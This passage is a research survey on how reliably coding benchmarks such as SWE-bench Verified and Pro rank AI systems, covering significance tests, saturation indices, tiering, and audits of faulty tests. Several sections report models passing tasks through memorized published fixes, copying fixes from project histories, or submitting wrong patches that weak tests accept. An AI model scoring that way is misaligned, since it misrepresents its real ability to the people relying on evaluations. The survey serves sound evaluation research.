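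| Runs | Average advantage of the best run (standard deviations) | In points, at a standard deviation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |

Scores also rise by chance when a developer tries several versions of a system and reports the highest score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with two systems of identical true ability. Reporting the best result inflated a system's score by 1.5 points when its developer tried 3 versions and by 4.0 points when the developer tried 50. A comparison between the two systems therefore partly measured how many versions each developer had tried. A simple remedy is to choose the version on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

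Even if every developer submits a single honest run, a leaderboard selects for luck as well as ability, so the top score is likely to be too high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on Verified by drawing thousands of random samples of its tasks and ranking 173 entries on each. They then compared the winner's score on each sample with the same entry's score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they concluded that the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

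### Testing many differences at once

When two models are equally good, a test at the 5% significance level still has a one in twenty chance of showing a significant difference. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 compares five models on two coding benchmarks, which makes ten pairs on each and twenty in all. If the models were all equally good, a reader who tested every pair would still find one significant difference on average.

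The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.25%. The *Holm correction* gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with the same 0.25% limit, then divides the 5% by 19 for the next smallest, by 18 for the one after, and so on until a p-value is above its limit. Either method makes small gaps harder to establish. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions each needed.

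### What evaluators should report

The researchers largely agree on what a good report contains. Miller recommends giving the number of tasks and the standard error with every score, plus the paired difference and its interval when comparing models. Bjarnason and colleagues want several runs per task and a power calculation beforehand, so that evaluators know how small a difference they can expect to detect. Wang asks leaderboards to publish results for each task, ideally from several attempts, so that outsiders can do the paired analysis themselves.

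Apart from the extra runs, most of this takes almost no extra work, since laboratories already have the task-level results. Practice has begun to change, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

A gap that fails a significance test may still be real. In the example with the 32-to-22 split, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to +4.9 points. B could be slightly better, but A is still the better choice for someone who has to decide on this evidence alone.

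Showing that two systems are equally good takes a separate test. The evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 1 point, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Claims like OpenAI's that GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra need this test, because the true gap can be larger than the measured one. If two systems tied on Verified but had different results on 54 tasks, the interval would extend 2.9 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 4,150 tasks if results differed at the same rate.

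## What happens when the leading systems solve the same tasks

A paired comparison of two systems uses only the tasks where their results differ. If the leading systems pass and fail nearly the same tasks, very few tasks help determine which is better, however large the benchmark is.

### Saturation and stagnation

AI researchers have long called a benchmark "saturated" once the best scores bunch together, without agreeing on a definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when it no longer reliably distinguishes the leading systems and their scores are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the leading systems are indistinguishable but score well below that maximum, the benchmark has *stagnated*. It may become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead. Reaching human performance is not enough for saturation, because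 models that all outperform people can still differ in performance.

To measure how tightly the top scores are packed, Akhtar and colleagues use a *saturation index* between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth systems, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Values from 0.7 count as high saturation and values from 0.9 as very high. The standard error comes from the formula for independent scores:

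SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m )

Normally *m* would be the number of tasks, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* instead, so 500 tasks count as about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and if *m* were *n*, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and almost always look unsaturated. But chance does affect scores less on a larger benchmark. On 500 tasks, using √*n* makes the standard error almost five times as large as the usual formula does.

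Suppose that the best system on SWE-bench Verified scores 79.2% and the fifth scores 78.0%. With the discounted number of tasks, the standard error is 12.3 points, R is 0.10 and the index is 0.99. With all 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 0.46 and the index is 0.81. Both values count as saturated, but other benchmarks change category completely. The table applies both versions to this example and to three benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues published the details:

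| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap from first to fifth (points) | Index with √*n* | Index with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (example) | 500 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks than to declaring a particular one saturated.

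The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. The top five systems on Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so they had almost no room to improve. The leaders on LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, were just as close together at about 79%, so their scores had stagnated well below the maximum.

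### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which they found in AI developers' reports. The sample includes SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high.

Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those less than two years old (54.5% versus 42.9%). The difference was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats it as suggestive rather than as a general rule about how benchmarks age. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for the number of tasks is partly built into the measure, because the saturation index falls as the number of tasks rises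 even if the scores stay the same.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Some, including the reasoning test ARC-AGI, still distinguished between the leading models after years of use. The benchmarks written by crowdworkers were older on average, which complicates the comparison.

Keeping the test data private showed no clear benefit. Private and public benchmarks had similar indices, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Benchmarks with documented faults were more often saturated, but they were also about 21 months older on average, so the study can't show whether the faults contributed.

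If the best models solve nearly all of a sound benchmark, they have probably mastered what it tests. Results are harder to interpret when a benchmark stops ranking models while many of its tasks remain unsolved, as is well documented for the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

### The tasks that still separate the leaders

The maintainers of SWE-bench publish each submission's result on every task, except for some submissions to the Multimodal leaderboard. Liu and colleagues used these results, retrieved on 30 July 2026, to audit 254 submissions without running a model: 134 to Verified, 24 to the full SWE-bench, 84 to Lite (a smaller selection from the full set) and 12 to Multimodal, whose issues include images.

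They counted the *informative tasks* for different groups of systems, meaning the tasks that some but not all of the group pass. A task that every system passes adds the same amount to every score, and a task that every system fails adds nothing to any of them. On Verified, the top ten all passed 285 tasks and all failed 51, which left 164 informative tasks:

| Systems compared | All pass | None passes | Informative tasks |
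|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| All 134 | at most 2 | at least 30 | 468 |

The top two systems each passed 396 tasks, or 79.2%. Both passed the same 378 tasks, and each passed 18 that the other failed.

Part of the decline from 468 to 36 is automatic, because a smaller group has fewer chances to disagree. Comparing groups of the same size avoids this problem. Half of the tasks were informative for the ten best submissions from 2024, compared with a third for the ten best from 2025. Only 6% were informative for the ten best from 2023, probably because those systems failed almost everything. A benchmark can thus be uninformative when it is too hard as well as when it is too easy.

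Liu and colleagues use *n*<sub>eff</sub> for the number of informative tasks, while Akhtar and colleagues use the same symbol for an unrelated quantity, their discounted number of tasks. For the top ten systems on Verified, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 164 in one paper and about 22 in the other.

Difficulty seems to explain much of the pattern. The engineers who reviewed Verified estimated how long each task would take before any of these systems existed. They expected 49% of the tasks that all ten systems passed to take less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 tasks that all ten failed. If faulty tests were the main cause, the estimates would not match the results so well. Still, about seven of the tasks that all ten failed looked easy to the engineers, and some of those may well be faulty.

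### How similar the solved sets are

Two systems with the same score could in principle have different strengths, for example if one were better at Django and the other at scientific software. To check this, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of the weaker system's solved tasks the stronger system also solved:

overlap = (tasks both solve) / (tasks the weaker system solves)

If each system's successes fell on tasks at random, the expected overlap would equal the stronger system's score. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median overlap was 0.935, against 0.774 expected by chance. The overlap was lower among weaker systems:

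| Tasks solved | Systems | Median overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 or more | 16 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| 300–369 | 38 | 0.913 | 0.708 |
| 200–299 | 48 | 0.828 | 0.530 |
| 100–199 | 23 | 0.712 | 0.370 |

However, any two competent systems should overlap more than random allocation predicts, because some tasks are easier than others for every system. The excess over chance was largest among the weakest systems. The overlap itself, rather than the excess, matters for the ranking because it leaves the leaders with few tasks on which to differ.

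Even the remaining disagreement may be mostly luck. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2's score with the nano-agent scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, or 5.5 tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, two runs of that agent would differ on an average of about 60 tasks (2 × 5.5²). Neighbouring entries in the top thirty differ on a median of 61. Devstral-2 scores lower than these entries, and stronger agents probably vary less between runs, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But the public data contain only one run per submission, so nobody can tell from them whether two entries differ because of skill or luck.

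### Internal consistency and item response theory

The designers of school and university exams have studied similar problems for decades. One of their measures, the *Kuder–Richardson formula 20* (KR-20), estimates how consistently a test's questions rank the people who take it. For a benchmark with *n* tasks it is

KR-20 = n / (n − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / V)

where *pᵢ* is the share of systems that pass task *i*, and *V* is the variance of the number of tasks that the systems pass. If the same systems tend to do well on every task, their totals spread far apart, *V* is large and KR-20 approaches 1. If systems pass different tasks with no common pattern, their successes largely cancel out and KR-20 is close to 0.

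On Verified, Liu and colleagues obtained a reliability of 0.994 for all 134 systems, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. By convention, a test needs a reliability of about 0.90 to support decisions about individuals and 0.70 for research on groups. Reliability normally drops when test-takers have similar ability, so a benchmark that reliably ranks a mixed field can still be a poor guide to the order of the top ten.

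*Item response theory* adds a separate estimate of difficulty for each task. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the probability that a system passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. A high discrimination means that the chance rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around that point. The task contributes *information* of *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the outcome is a toss-up. Adding up the information from all tasks and taking one over the square root gives the standard error of the ability estimate.

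Liu and colleagues fitted this model to the 468 tasks that were informative for the full field. The total information was 278 for a median system and 118 for one in the top ten, which gives standard errors of 0.060 and 0.092. Verified therefore measured a median system about one and a half times as precisely as one in the top ten.

Removing questions with low discrimination, the usual way to improve an exam, would not help here because the tasks that were uninformative for the top ten systems had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the informative ones (1.82). These tasks separate a 2023 system from a 2025 system very well, but they don't help distinguish between two of the best systems from 2025.

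*Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses the same approach to predict which tasks an agent will pass, splitting the agent's ability into one part for the model and another for the scaffold.

### Testing neighbours on the leaderboard

Liu and colleagues applied the paired test to each pair of neighbouring entries among the top thirty on Verified. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.545, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the median gap was a single task. Entries up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

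The same test gave a very different result on the full SWE-bench:

| Task set | Tasks | Systems tested | Range of scores (points) | Average gap between neighbours (tasks) | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 | 2.2 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 5 | 0 of 11 |
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 52 | 14 of 23 |

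Pairs of submissions are easier to separate on the full set because it has more tasks and its 24 submissions range from almost useless early systems to much better ones. The number of tasks seems to matter a great deal, since neighbouring pairs on Multimodal were 1.7 points apart on average, close to the 2.3 points on the full set, yet none of these pairs differed significantly.

Verified is also an extreme case compared with leaderboards for other kinds of tests. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions on academic subjects, and found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten were too close for a benchmark of that size to separate. When Kotawala corrected for questions on the same subject, the number rose to six. Kotawala used a stricter standard than Liu and colleagues, requiring a gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.

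Even when neighbouring entries on Verified are tied, readers can often use the leaderboard to tell an entry near the top of the first thirty from one near the bottom. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, and 41 did after the Holm correction.

### From ranks to tiers

One way to report such results is to group systems into *tiers*. Liu and colleagues formed theirs as follows:

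1. Sort the systems by score. The best one leads the first tier.
2. Compare the next system with the leader of the current tier, using the paired test.
3. If the p-value is at least 0.05, put the system in that tier. Otherwise, start a new tier with this system as its leader.
4. Repeat until every system has a tier.

This gave three tiers for the top thirty:

| Tier | Entries | Most tasks passed | Fewest tasks passed |
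|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 396 (79.2%) | 382 (76.4%) |
| 2 | 12 | 378 (75.6%) | 362 (72.4%) |
| 3 | 10 | 359 (71.8%) | 352 (70.4%) |

With the Holm correction, the same procedure gave only two tiers, with 19 and 11 entries.

The boundary between two tiers doesn't mark a jump in ability. The last entry in tier 1 passed 382 tasks and the first in tier 2 passed 378, and a direct comparison doesn't show that either is better. They are in different tiers because only one was close enough to the leader, which passed 396. Systems in the same tier may also differ in ability. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) instead proposes giving each system a range of plausible ranks, such as second to eleventh.

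Comparing every other system with the leader of a tier also produces too many false differences, because the leader is the top scorer among many systems and has probably been lucky. In simulations by Dong and colleagues with ten equally good agents, the Holm correction still created a false split 11–24% of the time when it was applied only to the comparisons with tier leaders.

Dong and colleagues therefore shuffled each task's results among the agents at random, which imitates a field of equally good agents. They then recorded the largest difference between any two agents, measured in standard errors. They repeated this many times to see how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance, and counted an observed difference only if it exceeded that level. This method reduced false splits to 3–6%.

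This method puts the top ten agents on Verified in a single tier. When it is applied to the top thirty, the first tier contains 23 agents. The first tier has 8, 19 or 23 members depending on the rule, so a published tier means little unless the rule is also given. The single tier for the top ten is also uncertain, because it split into two in 59% of the new samples that Dong and colleagues drew from the 500 tasks.

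The method can tell entries apart when their scores differ enough. It has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 points, and it correctly put ten entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten tiers. But the largest gap between neighbours in the current top ten is 1.4 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Since March 2025, the top ten has formed one or two tiers, and it now spans 3.6 points.

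The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form a single tier. Their scores range from 77.3% to 84.7% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an archived leaderboard from a company that contributed tasks to the benchmark. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points for a score of 84.7% on 89 tasks. The leaderboard reports margins of only 2.1 to 3.0 points, and Snorkel AI comments that the "rank order is real". The difference fits Wang's criticism that Terminal-Bench counts only the variation between runs. Even the reported margins are at least ten times as wide as the 0.2-point gap between first and second place.

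### Ranking fails before the tasks run out

Dong and colleagues report that no entry in the top ten on Verified passes more than about 80% of the tasks, but together they pass 91%. They conclude that the benchmark can no longer rank the leading systems, even though some tasks remain unsolved, and that pass/fail grading discards information that could still separate them. This leaderboard has stagnated by the definition that Akhtar and colleagues use.

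The 91% makes the remaining tasks look somewhat easier than they are, because ten systems together get ten attempts at each task. A single system would also pass more tasks in ten attempts than in one. Anthropic's reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence that most of the remaining tasks are solvable, although part of that score may reflect answers in its training data.

Liu and colleagues tried to spread out the crowded scores by removing tasks that no longer separated the systems. They rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that were informative for the top twenty. The range of scores widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three of the 29 neighbouring pairs swapped places, but still no pair differed significantly.

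The range is wider on the reduced benchmark because each task is worth more, 0.48 points when there are 209 tasks compared with 0.2 points when there are 500. The best and worst of the thirty entries were 44 tasks apart on the full benchmark and about 39 apart on the reduced one. The paired test already ignores tasks on which two systems agree, so deleting them adds no information. Dropping these tasks still saves money on every run, but the wider gaps don't mean that the measurement is more precise.

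Adding more tasks of the same kind is hardly more practical. Suppose that two systems get different results on 54 of 500 tasks, with one solving 28 of the 54 and the other solving 26. If new tasks split in the same proportions, the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks, 52 times as many, for the lead to become statistically significant. Liu and colleagues found that this multiple is typical for systems ranked next to each other at the top of Verified.

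Tasks that favour one system more consistently would help far more. If the better system won 60% of the discordant tasks instead of 52%, about 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest judging a new task by whether it adds to the disagreement between leading systems. But unreliable tests can also make systems disagree, so someone still has to check that the task is sound.

### Who is on the leaderboard

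Both audits of Verified depend on voluntary submissions. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced the origins of the 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard as of 18 September 2025. Companies had submitted 74 of them, including the top entry at the time, which scored 76.8%. Small companies had submitted 33 of the 74. A company has little reason to publish a poor result, so the leaderboard is not a representative sample of coding agents.

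Many of these entries also run on the same few models. Martinez and Franch found that Anthropic's Claude models dominated the leaderboard and that Claude 4 Sonnet powered the best results. Some of the overlap between leading entries may come from a shared model rather than from different laboratories' models becoming alike. The same audit by Liu and colleagues shows that the scaffold still makes a large difference, so a shared model doesn't guarantee a similar score. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions list a single model in a usable form, so the extent of sharing is hard to measure.

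The leaderboard is also out of date. All the submissions in the audit by Liu and colleagues date from 2023 to 2025, and the best score is 79.2%. Anthropic's system card from June 2026 lists much higher results:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% |

For these five models, the saturation index is only 0.08, even with the discounted number of tasks, compared with 0.99 for the example from the public leaderboard. The choice of systems can therefore determine whether the same benchmark looks saturated. However, four of the five are Anthropic's own models, and the top two are only 0.5 points apart, or two and a half tasks. A model at 95% has 25 tasks left to solve, so Verified has little room to measure further gains.

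## Faulty tests and how high a sound score can go

If OpenAI's current view of SWE-bench Verified is right, no system should score as high as 95% on it. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that about one task in six has tests or a description so flawed that even an excellent programmer would struggle to pass, which lowers scores. Other researchers have found that about half of the tasks have tests that accept wrong work, which raises scores. Either fault can put one of two equally good systems a point or two ahead.

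### Four kinds of faulty task

Some tests require a detail that the description never gives. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem but names its function differently fails with an import error before any test in that file runs. OpenAI uses this task, pylint-4551, as its main example of a test that is too narrow.

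Other tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. The algebra library SymPy has a function, `nthroot_mod`, that solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p*. Someone reported that it missed the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The pull request behind the task sympy-18199 fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. The task's description mentions only the first bug. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

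A task's description can also contradict its hidden test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions call for one space but the test requires two. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", a bug that the project later corrected.

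Finally, a test can be too weak to catch incorrect code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the charting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The function takes two lists of numbers, and the original test covers only the case where both have gaps. A patch from an IBM agent passes that test but stops with an error when only one list has gaps.

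### OpenAI's audit of Verified

For its first audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. When one of them reported a fault, another team checked it. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be faulty:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail | 35.5% | 49 |
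| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

All of these tasks had survived OpenAI's review of 2024, which looked for the same problems.

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain had called Verified's error rate relatively low, between 5% and 10%. They started from the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 of them, and found 14 invalid, or 35%. If 35% of all 85 are invalid, those invalid tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved brings the total to 10%. They judged tasks strictly to find an upper bound.

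OpenAI's 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above that bound. OpenAI looked at more tasks and used more reviewers on each, but its reviewers also found fault with a larger share of the tasks they reviewed, so the two teams probably had different standards. Both teams concentrated on tasks that models fail. This works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but it misses most tests that accept wrong work, because agents pass those tasks.

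### Scores above the calculated ceiling

If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, a system that solved all the others would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was just below this ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 have since exceeded it, scoring 88.6% and 95%.

Fable 5's score corresponds to 475 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. For a system that solves all the sound tasks and passes a share *g* of the faulty ones,

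score = (418 + 82*g*) / 500

A score of 95% requires a *g* of about 0.7. Small differences in *g* can produce the gaps in launch tables. If two systems both solve every sound task, but one passes 60% of the faulty tasks and the other 70%, their scores differ by 1.6 points.

Part of the explanation is that a faulty task may still be solvable. OpenAI's sample included any task that o3 failed to solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them on many of its 64 attempts. A test that rejects some correct solutions may still accept others. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared all 500 Verified tasks with the pull requests they came from and found a mismatch in 68. Of these, 14 were failed by all 131 leaderboard agents in the paper's data, but each of the other 54 was passed by at least one agent. If only those 14 were impossible, the ceiling would be 97.2%.

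Agents can also guess what a test requires when the description doesn't say. A programmer who follows the conventions of the surrounding code will often pick the expected error message or ordering. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and tests of each of the 500 Verified tasks and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks. The top thirty leaderboard entries still passed 31% of these on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

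The other possibility is that the model memorized the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that the model had memorized details of published fixes. An agent that names its function `get_annotation` gets the same credit whether it inferred the name or learned it from the fix in training.

Fable 5 solved 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 92 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, or 79%. The top thirty entries on the public leaderboard, which are older, averaged 31% on the flagged tasks. Newer models are surely better at reading a project's conventions, but remembering more of the answers would also produce a large increase on tasks with unstated requirements. The scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

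### The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified on 23 February 2026, it advised other developers to use the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro instead. It acknowledged that Pro was imperfect, but it had found fewer and milder signs than in Verified that models had been trained on the answers.

The next day, a programmer who had checked 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with Claude's help warned online that they seemed much worse than those in Verified. Many of the tests barely touched the feature they were supposed to check. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. Pro's makers had also added lists of requirements to help agents, and these often went far beyond what the tests check.

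OpenAI's own audit of Pro followed in July. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- Agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that nearby code would fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
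- Five experienced engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. The other 445 tasks got only the automatic check, so the true number could be higher.

On 8 July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI did not name a replacement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder.

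OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike Pro, because its GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 on it by a wide margin, but independent evidence supports the audit. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges looked only for overly strict tests and flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%).

### Why 70% is not a limit on Pro

When OpenAI's audit came out, the best reported score was already 80.3%, above the 70% that might seem to be the limit for an honest score if 30% of the tasks are broken. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, described a "noise ceiling" of about 70% and credited the idea to OpenAI. The agents in OpenAI's audit counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249, which would put such a ceiling at 72.6% and 65.9% respectively.

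The calculation treats every broken task as one that an agent must fail. However, "broken" also covers tasks whose tests are too weak, and these are easier to pass than they should be. According to OpenAI, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. That is about 30 and 69 tasks. Moving them back to the passable side gives a higher ceiling:

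| Review | Broken tasks | Mainly weak tests | Remaining broken tasks | Ceiling if agents fail all of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 30 | 170 | 76.7% |
| Engineers | 249 | 69 | 180 | 75.4% |

Fable 5 scored 80% on Pro, or about 585 tasks, which is still 24 to 34 tasks above these figures. As on Verified, it must have passed some tasks with unfair tests or descriptions, so a model can score above even the adjusted ceiling.

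A score below the ceiling also does not show whether a system still has sound tasks to solve, or how many. One agent may score 70% because strict tests reject some of its correct solutions, while another may reach the same score because weak tests accept some of its incomplete ones.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Researchers have measured the effect of weak tests by running tougher ones on patches that agents had already submitted. Their estimates vary enormously.

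SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's whole test suite on the passing patches of three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between the passing patches and the reference solutions, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that wrong patches inflated the three agents' scores by about 6 points.

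Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a model write additional tests and found 26 Verified tasks whose original tests were insufficient. They also found that the part of the grading software that reads test results sometimes mistook other text for the name of a test. On one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test that had to pass. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks, though most did not change a result. Correcting both problems changed the ranking of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries and turned Amazon's sole first place into a tie.

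The most aggressive attempt is Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. Their method has these main steps:

1. A language model writes new tests for the issue. It then generalises any that depend on how the reference solution happens to be written.
2. An analysis of the program finds lines of code that are connected to the fix but that no test runs. The model writes tests for those lines.
3. The model makes subtly altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong.
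4. The model adds tests that catch the wrong versions and loosens tests that reject the correct ones.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top thirty entries on Verified. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the leading entry dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, so Pro's harder tasks do not have better tests.

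Yu, Cao and colleagues found that UTBoost's tests lowered the same thirty scores by only 0.7 points. The gap between 0.7 and 14.6 points partly reflects how thoroughly each method searches for mistakes, but it also depends on what counts as a mistake. One task was to simplify how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches leave out this conversion. They pass the original test, which uses a text password, but fail the new test, which also tries other types such as numbers. The issue does not mention such passwords, so one could equally say that the new test adds an unstated requirement.

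Brand and Denain had warned about this risk, since tests that only the reference solution can pass make a task harder or even impossible. When Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their results by hand, they found such tests for 53 tasks and corrected them. Excluding those tasks entirely reduces the average fall to 11.2 points. They also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47% to wrong logic and 35% to fixes that handle the main case but miss others. Rejections for missed cases are the most open to dispute, but wrong logic is hard to defend, so a substantial part of the inflation is probably real.

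### What correcting the tests does to the ranking

Weak tests inflate some agents' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. Dong and colleagues used the SWE-ABS tests to check the top thirty entries as of September 2026. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Inflation varied between agents with a spread of about 2 points, while adjacent entries on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. An agent can therefore lead by 2 points only because its mistakes are harder for the benchmark's own tests to catch.

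Correcting the tests still left no neighbouring pair distinguishable. The correction reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, but when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random, that also reversed about eight, with a range of 4 to 11. Almost any change of this size would therefore have shuffled the order of neighbours.

The correction did matter for larger groups. It shrank the first tier of the top thirty from 23 agents to five. Better tests thus helped identify a leading group, though they could not rank the agents within it.

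When Wang, Xu and He removed their 68 mismatched tasks, 84 of 131 agents changed rank, most by one or two places. Judging by the random deletion, many of those changes might have happened if they had removed any 68 tasks.

Correcting tests that are too strict raises scores. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed no other tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. If every newly accepted patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top thirty entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, and 28 entries would change rank. These gains are upper bounds, because some of the accepted patches are probably wrong.

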